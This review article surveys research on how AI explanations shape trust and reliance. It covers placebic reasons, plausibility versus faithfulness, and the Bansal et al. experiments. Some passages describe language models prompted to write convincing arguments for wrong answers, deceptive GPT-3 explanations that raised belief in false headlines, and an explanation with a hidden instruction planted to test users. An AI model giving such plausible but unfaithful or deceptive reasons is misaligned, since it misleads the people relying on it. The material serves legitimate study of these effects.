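# AI explanations that create an impression of competence: the evidence and what it means for explainable AI design

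## What an explanation should do, and how it can impress without informing

Explainable AI is research that tries to give people reasons for what an AI system does. An explanation here means anything shown with a system's answer as a reason for it, such as highlighted words, a heat map, a set of similar cases, or a paragraph of prose. It is meant to help people accept the answer when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. In many experiments, explanations instead led people to accept more right and wrong answers alike, or to think better of the system, while hardly improving their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

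Consider the question of whether gorillas have twice as many hairs per square inch as humans. They don't. The densities are similar, and gorillas look hairier because their hair is coarser and more prominent. But a language model, prompted to defend the wrong answer, wrote that humans average 1,000 to 2,000 hairs per square inch and gorillas roughly 3,000 to 4,000, and added that the dense fur keeps the animals warm and protects them from insects. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, used this answer and others like it in an experiment with 308 American adults. Participants saw answers from a fictitious assistant called Theta, which was right half the time, and never learned which half. Some answers came with a supporting paragraph and some came bare. (Some also came with links to sources; the figures here are for answers without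 them.)

Participants agreed with 78.2% of the wrong answers even without a paragraph attached, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding a paragraph raised agreement only to 82.8%, but it changed participants' opinions of the answers much more. On a seven-point scale for whether the response justified its answer well, wrong answers rose from 2.81 to 5.51. Right answers with a paragraph scored 5.52, so the ratings were almost identical for right and wrong answers. The share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer fell from 65.3% to 27.6%.

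### The aims of explainable AI and the forms it takes

Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the explainable AI programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, start with a practical problem. A manager who relies on a simple statistical model can inspect it, see that it is reasonable and defend it to shareholders or a regulator. The manager can do none of this with a deep neural network, and explanations were supposed to make it possible. Mueller and colleagues accept that explaining involves persuading, but insist that persuasion "comes only as a consequence of understanding" how the system works and what mistakes it can make. Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, describe the same hope in terms of a user's mental model, or picture of what a system can and cannot do. A good explanation should make that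 picture more accurate.

Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) argue in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* that trust can come before explanation. Their formal model treats explaining as a search through the explainer's concepts for one the listener already has. This search can run out of time even when both parties are honest and share knowledge, and the listener may then simply trust the explainer. The researchers worry that language models make this easy by producing reasons that seem compelling but are spurious.

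Feature highlights, one of several forms of explanation used in the experiments, mark the parts of the input that supposedly weighed most in the answer. The best-known method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016. To explain why a classifier labelled a film review positive, LIME makes many copies of the review with random words deleted and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a simple linear formula that predicts the classifier's output from the remaining words, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The interface highlights the words that count most in that formula. The highlights therefore describe the formula, which approximates the classifier's behaviour on texts close to that one review.

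A heat map similarly marks the supposed evidence in warm colours, often over an image. Explanations by similar cases give the user examples to compare. For instance, a system that has named the bird in a photograph shows other photographs, with known species, that it treats as close to this one.

Written rationales are explanations in sentences. Older systems often produced them with a text generator trained on explanations written by people. Language models now write their own, either after the answer or before it, as a reasoning trace (the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer). Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, call these self-explanations and remark that the prose format gives a strong impression of transparency. People tend to prefer longer and more detailed responses, and developers tune language models on people's preferences,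 so models now include explanations by default, as Kim and colleagues point out.

That paragraph argues for the answer but need not describe how the model reached it, and users do not reliably notice the difference. When Kim and colleagues watched 16 people work through questions with ChatGPT, nine took at least some of its responses as a more or less true account of how it had reached the answer. Three participants, all well informed about language models, flatly rejected the idea.

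### Five outcomes that are easy to confuse

Whether an explanation "worked" depends on what the experimenter measured, and five different measurements go under that name.

Perceived competence is how capable users believe the system to be. Researchers measure it with ratings, such as agreement on a five-point scale that the system is competent. Stated trust is also a self-reported attitude, but it is broader, since someone may think a system capable and still not want to depend on it. Reliance is behaviour, namely whether a person follows the AI's answer. A clerk in a hurry, for example, may follow a system she distrusts. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, criticise the many studies that treat trust and reliance as interchangeable. They argue that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and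 self-confidence also affect what people do.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, distinguishes overreliance, which is following the AI when it is wrong, from under-reliance, which is rejecting it when it is right. The goal is discrimination, the ability to accept right answers and reject wrong ones, and a high rate of reliance is not evidence of it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss reasoning questions with a language model that argued either always for the right answer or always for a wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the assistant that was always right 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always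 wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

Researchers can also test directly whether people understand a system by asking them to predict what the model will do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed people a model's answer to one question and asked them to predict its answer to an altered version. People predicted better when they could read the model's self-explanation, though the size of the gain depended heavily on how the question had been altered. This is a real benefit, but someone who can predict a model's answer may still not know whether it is true.

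The last outcome, accuracy of the final decision, is the one a hospital or a bank cares about most. It too can mislead, as the arithmetic below shows, even though it looks like the safest to measure.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that plausibility and faithfulness should be kept separate. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. In a follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they added that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model's answer is correct. Their example of the danger is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation shows the model's reasoning. If the explanation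 is plausible but unfaithful, that may be the worst case, because the judge then makes a legally binding decision based on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an invented heat map for text that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon find the maps that highlight content words more convincing, follow the model when they see them, and make better decisions, even though every map misrepresents what the model used. Their decisions improve because how good the explanation looks correlates with whether the answer is right.

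The reverse of the same example shows how an explanation can impress without informing. If the reasons given for right and wrong answers look equally good, they can make people more likely to accept both without helping them tell which is right. Language models are well equipped to produce such reasons. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,000 human judgments of how plausible the candidate answers to common-sense questions were. On average, model-written arguments for an answer raised its ratings and arguments against it lowered them, even though everyone is an expert in common sense.

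People cannot check an explanation's faithfulness just by reading it, because they would already need to know how the model reasoned. They have to test it against the model. A heat map marks the parts of the input that supposedly mattered, so a researcher can delete those parts and see whether the answer changes. Even this test is unreliable with language models. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a model may still predict a text's sentiment after a researcher removes every word that expresses it, because the model can fall back on what it learned in training. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

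Self-explanations can carry some information about a model's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg wanted researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, and recent results support this view. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), one set of language models predicted the behaviour of another, with and without the other's self-explanations. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models which small edits to an input would change their own decisions, and larger models more often named edits that did. However, one style of prompt produced edits that agreed better with human reasoning but were less faithful to the model, so a developer who tuned the explanations to please readers would have chosen that prompt.

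### Why average accuracy can mislead

Take a task with two possible answers, such as yes or no. The AI is right in a proportion p of cases. Call R the rate at which a person accepts its right answers and W the rate at which they accept its wrong ones. In a two-choice task, rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one, so

final accuracy = p × R + (1 − p) × (1 − W).

The difference between R and W is a simple gauge of discrimination. Now suppose that an explanation makes people more willing to accept whatever the AI proposes, so that R and W both rise by the same amount d. Discrimination has not changed at all. Accuracy gains p × d from the extra right answers accepted and loses (1 − p) × d from the extra wrong ones, so it changes by

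(2p − 1) × d.

With an AI that is right 84% of the time and an explanation that adds 5 percentage points to acceptance across the board, that is 0.68 × 5, a gain of 3.4 points. The same explanation, with the same effect on people, gives quite different results beside weaker systems:

| AI accuracy (p) | Extra right answers accepted, per 100 decisions | Extra wrong answers accepted, per 100 decisions | Change in final accuracy |
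|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 4.2 | 0.8 | +3.4 points |
| 0.50 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 2.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 point |

A rise in average accuracy can therefore come from persuasion alone. Compared with a recommendation-only condition, in which people see the AI's answer without an explanation, the 84% system with its explanation would show a gain of 3.4 points. An experimenter might well report that the explanation had helped people judge the advice. But anything that raised acceptance by the same amount would produce the same gain, even if it gave people no information about whether the advice was correct. The effect grows as the AI gets more accurate, because 2p − 1 approaches 1.

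Schoeffer and colleagues prove a closely related result. If people cannot tell right advice from wrong at all, their expected accuracy rises linearly with the share of advice they accept, with the same slope of 2p − 1, and never exceeds the AI's accuracy. Such people cannot reach complementary performance, the goal of much of this research, in which person and AI together do better than either alone. Schoeffer and colleagues also construct a case in which the AI is right 70% of the time and two explanations each raise people's accuracy from 50% to 60%. With one explanation, people follow the AI in 30% of cases, less often than before, and they follow only correct advice. With the other, they follow it in 90% of cases, and they reject only correct advice.

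Real explanations seldom move R and W by exactly the same amount. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, acceptance rose by 11 points for right answers (from 67.2% to 78.2%) and by 4.6 points for wrong ones. With p at 0.5, participants' scores rise by 3.2 points, from 44.5% to 47.7%. Part of this gain may come from better discrimination between right and wrong answers, although the researchers reported no significant difference between the two rises in acceptance. Participants would still have scored higher by agreeing with everything Theta told them.

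Average accuracy can also rise while people become clearly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. If an AI is right 84% of the time, an explanation could raise acceptance of its right answers by 2 percentage points and of its wrong answers by 10, and average accuracy would still rise by 0.08 of a point, because right answers outnumber wrong ones by more than five to one.

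## Reasons without content: from the copying machine to placebo explanations of AI

If an explanation can make people accept both right and wrong answers, it may not need to contain any information. Psychologists tested this idea on requests between people decades before anyone tested it on AI, and explainable AI researchers still cite the result.

### The copying machine

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, describe an experiment at a library photocopier in New York. When someone was about to pay for copies, an experimenter walked over, said how many pages he or she had, and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others heard a real reason, that the experimenter was in a rush. The rest heard "May I use the xerox machine, because I have to make copies?" This has the grammar of a reason but adds no information, since making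 copies is what the machine is for. Langer and colleagues called such a reason "placebic".

The experimenter had either 5 or 20 pages. The favour counted as small if the other person had more pages to copy than the experimenter, and as large if they had fewer. This is how many of the 120 adults agreed:

| Reason given | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% (9 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
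| Empty ("I have to make copies") | 93% (14 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Real ("I'm in a rush") | 94% (15 of 16) | 42% (10 of 24) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for a small favour, but no better than giving no reason for a large one. Langer and colleagues attributed both results to a learned script in which people agree to a favour when it comes with a reason. In their account, people follow the script when little is at stake, without considering the reason's content. A large favour is more of a burden, so they listen to the reason and notice that it is empty.

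The same team also sent 40 secretaries a memo that asked them only to return it to a room that did not exist. The team had first checked wastepaper baskets to see what office memos usually looked like, and found that most were unsigned requests. Nine of the ten secretaries who received an unsigned request returned it, compared with 60% of those whose memo was signed or phrased as a demand.

These numbers are small for such a famous effect. For the small favour, the difference between giving no reason and giving an empty one was five people. One of the two experimenters knew the hypothesis. For the large favour, the evidence that a real reason did better than an empty one fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

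Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, ran three more copying-machine studies and concluded that people do think about what they hear. In the first, with 82 people, fewer agreed when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick". The two requests have the same form, so people following the script should have treated them alike. The other two studies, with 42 and 96 people, compared reasons like these with the wordings from 1978. The selfish reason again got less compliance, and neither study reproduced the original results.

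Her selfish excuse alone does not settle the matter, because a person might notice a rude reason and still let an empty one pass. The failure to replicate is more damaging, but it has not slowed citations much. *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, counts 1,514 citations of the 1978 paper, 55 of them in 2023, and gives examples that mention the finding without scepticism.

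### Placebo explanations in an app

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested the idea with software rather than favours. Thirty people in Munich, all with a background in information technology, used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for a fictional mother, a 47-year-old nurse who wanted to lose four to six kilograms in three months. The app recommended salad for lunch, although salad was what she liked least.

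Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The last ten saw real explanations, which described how the app worked out calorie and nutrient needs from the mother's details and how certain it was of each recommendation. (There was no working algorithm behind any of this. The researchers had fixed the recommendations in advance.)

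Only two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of those given placebic explanations and all ten of those given real ones. People also agreed more strongly with real explanations, with six choosing "strongly agree" compared with three in the placebic group. But eight people in the placebic group felt they had understood how the app processed the data, compared with six in the group that received an actual account of it and two in the group without explanations.

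The groups also behaved differently. Nobody in the group without explanations picked the salad, and all ten cited the mother's dislike of it. Four people picked it in each of the other groups. This may not be a pure placebo effect on reliance, because the placebic text had some content. People read that the recommended meal would give the best result, since the algorithm had calculated it. That is a poor argument, but it still contains a promise, and the four who chose salad in that group said they wanted the best possible result for the mother. In the group with real explanations, the four who chose it cited the system's high certainty.

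Eiband and colleagues had ten people per group and reported their results descriptively, without statistical tests. They recommended that later experiments include a placebo group as a baseline, but few have. A larger study that did, *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), produced results less favourable to placebic explanations. In it, 189 Americans chose the age at which fictional people should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension, to collect the most over their lifetimes. Participants practised on ten cases, seeing the best age after each answer, and then took a test of ten more cases without help. During practice, one group saw no explanations, one saw placebic explanations and one saw explanations the researchers called actionable.

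For a person who should wait until 70, the placebic explanation was that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. The actionable explanation was that this person would live long and should therefore file later to get higher monthly payments. Only the actionable explanation contains a rule that someone could apply to the next case. On the test, people who had practised with actionable explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, against 3.05 years for the placebic group and 2.87 for the group without explanations. Their lead over the placebic group was statistically significant, but their lead over the group without explanations was significant only when measured by the bonus money people earned for accuracy, not by years of error.

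The two groups that saw explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent, which matches the Munich result that people liked empty reasons as much as useful ones. Shymanski and colleagues had also predicted that placebic explanations would satisfy people more than no explanations, but they found no such difference. They tested this prediction indirectly, using ratings of the practice session, because people who had seen no explanations could hardly rate the agent that gave them.

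The script that Langer and colleagues proposed is social, and people may not fully apply it to machines. A study by Bingjie Liu, reviewed by Shymanski and colleagues, found that placebic explanations increased trust when they seemed to come from a human but not when they seemed to come from a machine. Lee and colleagues found that such explanations made human comment moderators look less biased but didn't have this effect for AI moderators. However, Pias and colleagues found that placebic explanations strongly increased people's agreement with an AI classifier.

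### Reasons that people marked down

The idea that the mere presence of a reason impresses people is poorly supported when the reason has visible faults. Such reasons are a harder test of the idea than empty ones, which give the reader nothing to object to.

Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed 60 students a system that supposedly told cats from dogs. Each student reviewed 40 photographs with the system's labels, which were right either 70% or 95% of the time. Some students saw only the labels, while others also saw red boxes marking the regions that had supposedly determined each label. Depending on the student, the boxes covered either eyes, ears, snouts and paws, or background trees and nondescript patches of fur. The researchers had drawn all the boxes by hand and checked with other volunteers that the first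 kind looked like good explanations and the second kind like bad ones.

The students then looked at 50 new photographs and predicted whether the system would label each one correctly. They also estimated its accuracy as a percentage. Those who had seen boxes on trees and fur rated the system as less accurate on both measures than those who had seen no boxes, although it had been right equally often for both groups. Those who had seen boxes on faces and paws did not rate it as more accurate than those who had seen no boxes.

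Two features of the design help explain that. Anyone can tell a cat from a dog, so the students could check every label themselves and didn't need to infer the system's competence from its explanations. They also had to rate forty times how well a highlight explained its label, which made it difficult to overlook an irrelevant highlight, such as a box around a tree.

The students could judge only how plausible the boxes were. As Nourani and colleagues point out, a real classifier might well base its decisions on a patch of grass, and a box around the grass would then be the accurate explanation. A developer would lose users' confidence by showing that box, but would keep their confidence by drawing it around the ears instead.

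Written arguments can also have faults. *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on their effect with 1,192 Americans. Participants rated how true a statement seemed on a scale from 1 to 5, saw an AI's verdict, and could then revise their rating. Half the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, "This is true" or "This is false", and others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early language model. In one false headline, for example, the reproductive health organisation Planned Parenthood announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation called this true and described a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh.

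A wrong verdict without a reason raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32. For true headlines, the bare verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points and the explanation took off a further 0.72. (The other half of the study used trivia, and is shakier. One of its printed examples counts as true the statement that an aircraft's black box is black. Flight recorders are bright orange, as the supposedly deceptive explanation correctly stated.)

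The researchers also sorted the explanations by logical validity, calling an explanation invalid if it could be true without the verdict being true. Participants believed false headlines less when the deceptive explanation was invalid (regression coefficient −0.35, p = 0.02). The researchers found no significant effect of validity for true headlines. So participants responded, at least some of the time, to whether the argument supported the verdict and not just to the presence of an argument. This gave them limited protection, because a valid argument can start from a false premise. A good score on a standard test of reflective thinking did not reliably protect participants either, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation.

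*Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), a study of trust in language models' responses, offers a similar hint. When the researchers had a model misrepresent its reasoning, participants ranking several responses reported less trust in it.

### Nonsense that sounds relevant

A box around a tree is visibly irrelevant, but language models can write explanations that look relevant and are just as uninformative. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) called these "bogus explanations" and tested them using the Eurovision Song Contest.

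Eighty people heard short clips of ten old entries, read the lyrics, and guessed whether each song had finished first or last. They could then change their answers after seeing predictions from an AI called ABBA-cadabra, which the researchers had rigged to be right exactly half the time. Forty also saw explanations. To make these, the researchers picked a line of the lyrics at random, told ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most, and asked it to explain. For an Austrian entry predicted to win, the explanation cited determination and perseverance in the chosen line. It also praised the singer's emotive delivery and the upbeat tempo, although participants had been told that the AI knew only the artist, the country and the lyrics.

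None of them remarked on the discrepancy. Of the 23 who commented on the explanations' plausibility, only two called them implausible, although five objected that the AI had too little information. On a trust scale from −2 to 2, the median score was −0.22 among people given bogus explanations and −0.55 among people given none. Yet seven people in the group with explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten in the group without.

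These results are too weak to show that nonsense explanations improve what people say about a system while making them less willing to follow it. Only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire, none of the differences was statistically significant, and people in both groups switched in about 8% of the cases where the AI contradicted them. The group with explanations was also better at the task before it saw any AI output (70% correct against 63%), which gave it less reason to switch. The study does show that people found explanations built around random lyrics plausible, but this did not make them act on the explanations, and most kept the answer they had already committed to.

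*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner comparison, but with language models in place of human readers. The models judged how far off a forecast of a household's electricity use was likely to be, given no explanation, the right explanation, or one written for a different week. Accuracy hardly differed (45.0%, 47.9% and 45.8%, respectively). Mean confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. The wrong explanation was fluent and on topic, and it raised confidence about as much as the right one, though its effect just missed statistical significance. Both increases were small, and people may well respond differently.

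### Presence or relevance

A reason probably has to look relevant before it impresses anyone. Buçinca and colleagues proposed in 2021 that any reason could work as a general signal of competence. If that were true, boxes around trees should have helped the cat-and-dog system, or at least not harmed it, and an argument that did not follow should have persuaded people as well as one that did. The evidence that merely giving a reason is enough comes mostly from five people at a photocopier, whose behaviour Folkes could not reproduce, and three groups of ten in Munich.

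An explanation needs little to look relevant. A randomly chosen line of lyrics did once ChatGPT had written a paragraph around it, and so did the statement that an algorithm needs your details because they are necessary for the algorithm. Looking relevant also matters only if people read the explanation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe et al., 2025) reports a later experiment in which 283 people predicted whether university students would drop out, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. In one of the explanations, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong option, and 87% of those who saw that explanation did not follow the instruction. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice.

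They paid some attention to the explanations. People who saw a full paragraph took about four times as long over their final decision as people who saw no explanation. But they took only a little over half as long when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed, and in the trial with the hidden instruction it had agreed with every one of them. This fits the part of the 1978 account that seems most worth keeping, that people examine a reason when they have some cause to. The students in the cat-and-dog experiment had to examine every highlight because the researchers made them rate it. Users of an ordinary product don't have to do this, so a box around a tree might do much less harm to the product's reputation.

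## Highlighted words and law-exam arguments: Bansal and colleagues, 2021

Most of the placebo experiments were small and mainly measured people's opinions of a system. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, instead measured how accurately 1,626 people made decisions alone or with an AI. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, including wrong ones, but people were no more accurate with explanations than with a simple confidence score.

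### Studies in which the AI did better alone

Earlier studies had reported that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations, on tasks as different as spotting fake hotel reviews and estimating house prices. Bansal and colleagues compared eight of these studies and found the same pattern in all of them. People did better with the AI than without it, but the AI would have done better still without the people. Three of the eight look like this:

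| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Guessing a person's income bracket | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the nutrition of a meal | 46% | 75% | 74% |

When a paper contained several experiments, Bansal and colleagues picked the one in which the person and the AI were most evenly matched, so the full set of results probably looks worse.

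In the hotel-review study, the AI's help raised people's accuracy by more than 23 percentage points. But someone who accepted every recommendation without reading the reviews would have scored 87%, so agreeing with the AI more often was enough to raise accuracy. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the study in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They calculated the score of an ideal decision-maker who chooses, for each review, between the person's answer and the AI's. This score was only marginally higher than the AI's own, so people could add almost nothing to the AI's answers, and an explanation could hardly help them do so.

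Bansal and colleagues argued that researchers should aim for complementary performance instead. If people with an AI do no better than the AI alone, a developer who cares only about accuracy should let the AI decide by itself, though there may still be legal or moral reasons to keep a judge or a doctor in charge. Complementary performance is hard to achieve. *ComplLLM* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

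Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally accurate, to give the two together a fair chance of outperforming either alone. If people and the AI make different mistakes, each can correct some of the other's, and a person can't get the best score by always agreeing with the AI.

### Three tasks and an assistant called Marvin

In two of the tasks, people decided whether a review was mostly positive or mostly negative. One used 50 beer reviews and the other 50 Amazon book reviews. The third task was 20 four-option logic questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. For every task the researchers trained a version of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. In pilot tests, unaided people had scored 87% on beer reviews, 85% on book reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions. The researchers then selected items on which the AI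 scored 84%, 84% and 65%, so it got eight beer reviews, eight book reviews and seven LSAT questions wrong.

The participants were American workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each did one task under one condition, with about 100 people per condition. They knew the AI as Marvin, and after every answer they learned whether they had been right.

For each task, one group worked without Marvin. Another saw Marvin's recommendation and its confidence, given as a percentage. The remaining groups also saw an explanation. Bansal and colleagues considered confidence the proper baseline because most classifiers can produce it and it tends to be lower when the classifier is wrong. An explanation is worth adding only if it helps people more than the confidence score already does. Neural networks' raw scores are often misleading, so for the review tasks the researchers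 first used separate data to adjust them to match how often the classifier was right.

The simplest explanation covered only the recommended answer. On the review tasks, it used LIME to highlight the words that supported that answer. A second version covered the top two answers, so it also highlighted, in another colour, the words that supported the second answer.

In a pilot with 150 people and a simpler classifier, the researchers had tried explaining only the recommended answer and explaining both answers. Explaining only the recommended answer made people slightly more accurate when the classifier was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Both effects were weaker when people saw the evidence for each side. This suggested a third version, the adaptive explanation, which covers only the recommended answer when the AI is confident and both answers when it is not. In one example, Marvin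 wrongly recommended "positive" for a book review with 62.7% confidence. Because the confidence was low, the interface highlighted both the most positive sentence and the most negative one.

People in the pilot had also complained that some highlights made no sense. So for the main experiment, one of the researchers picked a short, convincing phrase by hand for each side of every review, and a further group on each review task saw these highlights. These expert highlights were meant to show how well explanations could work if their quality were not a problem. The researchers used them only in adaptive form.

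People wrote all the LSAT explanations, because the researchers found no automated method that could produce reasonable ones. The preparation book explained why each correct option was correct, and one researcher shortened these passages to at most two sentences. The same researcher then wrote an argument for every wrong option in the same tone and at a similar length. When Marvin recommended a wrong option, participants read the argument for it. None of these arguments described how Marvin had reached its answer, so in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms they could be plausible but not faithful.

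Bansal and colleagues designed the pay to discourage blind agreement. On the reviews, participants earned 5 cents for each correct answer, plus 50 cents if they scored above 90% or a dollar if they scored above 95%. The AI was right 84% of the time, so copying it would not earn either bonus. The LSAT scheme was less effective, because it paid bonuses at 30%, 50% and 85%, and copying the AI would earn all but the last. Someone who copied all of the AI's LSAT answers would have earned at least $6.65, slightly more than the $6.30 participants earned on average.

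### Better than either alone, with or without explanations

On beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and Marvin, the AI, scored 84%. People who saw Marvin's recommendation and confidence scored 89%. People who also saw highlights for the recommended answer scored 88%, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = .24). The difference was also not significant for book reviews (p = .22) or LSAT questions (p = .64). Every group that worked with Marvin showed complementary performance, meaning they did better than both people alone and Marvin alone. But no type of explanation improved scores significantly compared with showing only the recommendation and confidence, and expert highlights did no better than LIME's.

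The beer-review experiment is unlikely to have missed a benefit because it was too small. Each group had about 100 people, and the standard deviations of their scores were 5 and 6 percentage points, so the true effect of the highlights probably lay between a loss of two and a half points and a gain of about half a point. The LSAT comparison is less precise because each person answered only 20 questions.

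Without the confidence-only group, the researchers would have compared people alone, at 82%, with people who saw explanations, at 88%. They could then have reported that explanations led to complementary performance, although the recommendation and its confidence score had produced the whole gain.

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) used the released data to examine whether complementary performance would hold for other questions of the same kind. They concluded that it would for both sorts of review but could not confirm it for the LSAT, where people with Marvin scored 4.2 points higher than the better of the two alone, with plausible values ranging from −2.1 to 9.9. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that another LSAT study, from 2025, did not find complementary performance. A language model's help raised people's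 accuracy by 10% but left them 4% below the model alone.

### What happened when Marvin was wrong

The averages combine two opposite effects. When Marvin was right, people who saw an explanation of its recommended answer were more accurate than people who saw only its confidence, but when it was wrong, they were less accurate on beer reviews and LSAT questions. Bansal and colleagues said the explanations made people more likely to accept Marvin's recommendation whether or not it was correct, though they reported no significance tests for the results split this way.

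The beer results may be somewhat worse than that description suggests. Marvin was right about 42 of the 50 beer reviews, so average accuracy would have risen if explanations had increased acceptance of right and wrong recommendations equally. Instead, it fell by about a point. Taken at face value, this means acceptance of wrong recommendations rose more than five times as much as acceptance of right ones. This may be partly because people already accepted most of the right ones, leaving little room for an increase.

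Riedl and Weidmann's figures also show how much Marvin's mistakes cost people. They pooled all the groups that worked with Marvin, and their results imply the following accuracies:

| Task | Marvin right: people alone | Marvin right: people with Marvin | Marvin wrong: people alone | Marvin wrong: people with Marvin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 89% | 95% | 81% | 70% |
| Beer reviews | 81% | 92% | 86% | 73% |
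| LSAT questions | 58% | 83% | 59% | 44% |

People did worse with Marvin than without it on each of the 23 items it got wrong, so the whole gain in average accuracy came from items it got right. If people had taken Marvin's answer whenever it was right and otherwise answered as they would have alone, they would have scored about 97% on book reviews, 98% on beer reviews and 86% on the LSAT. Participants achieved 38%, 36% and 21% of the improvement this would have brought.

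Guo and colleagues used the LSAT data to separate two ways of losing points. People may follow the AI too often overall, or they may follow it about as often as they should but on the wrong questions. Participants did follow Marvin somewhat too often, but nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss. A general warning to trust Marvin less would therefore have helped little. Participants needed a way to tell which of its answers to doubt, and an argument for whatever Marvin had recommended did not provide one.

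### The exception for book reviews

When Marvin was wrong about a book review, the highlights for its recommended answer seemed to help. People who saw them were 5% more accurate on these reviews than people who saw only Marvin's confidence. But people with Marvin still did worse on these reviews than people working alone, so the highlights at best reduced the harm from Marvin's mistakes.

Bansal and colleagues suggested that Marvin's mistakes on book reviews were easy to spot. Most people working alone judged most of these reviews correctly, so participants may have noticed the errors and learned to rely on Marvin less, however convincing the highlights were. Participants' later comments fit this explanation. In the comments analysed, 30% of people who had judged book reviews said they mostly ignored Marvin, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for the LSAT. One had followed its advice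 for a few rounds and "stopped after I got 2 incorrect answers."

The researchers offered this only as a guess, and it has two problems. First, Marvin's mistakes were apparently no easier to spot on book reviews than on beer reviews, where the highlights did harm. As the table shows, people working alone were right about 81% of the book reviews that Marvin got wrong and about 86% of the corresponding beer reviews. This does not rule the guess out, because an average can hide one or two very hard reviews. Second, people who saw only Marvin's confidence met the same mistakes and got the same feedback, so they should have learned the same lesson unless the highlights made the mistakes more noticeable.

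That may have happened occasionally. Across the tasks, 17 participants wrote that they had used explanations to check Marvin's reasoning, and one became cautious because Marvin "focuses on the wrong points at times." There may also be nothing to explain, since Marvin was wrong about only eight book reviews and an improvement of 5% comes to less than half a review per person.

### Why adaptive explanations changed agreement but not accuracy

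Adaptive explanations partly worked as intended. When Marvin's confidence was low, people who saw the evidence for both answers agreed with it less often than people who saw only the evidence for its recommendation. But people given adaptive explanations were not significantly more accurate overall than people who saw only Marvin's confidence (p = .31 for beer reviews, .28 for book reviews and .87 for the LSAT).

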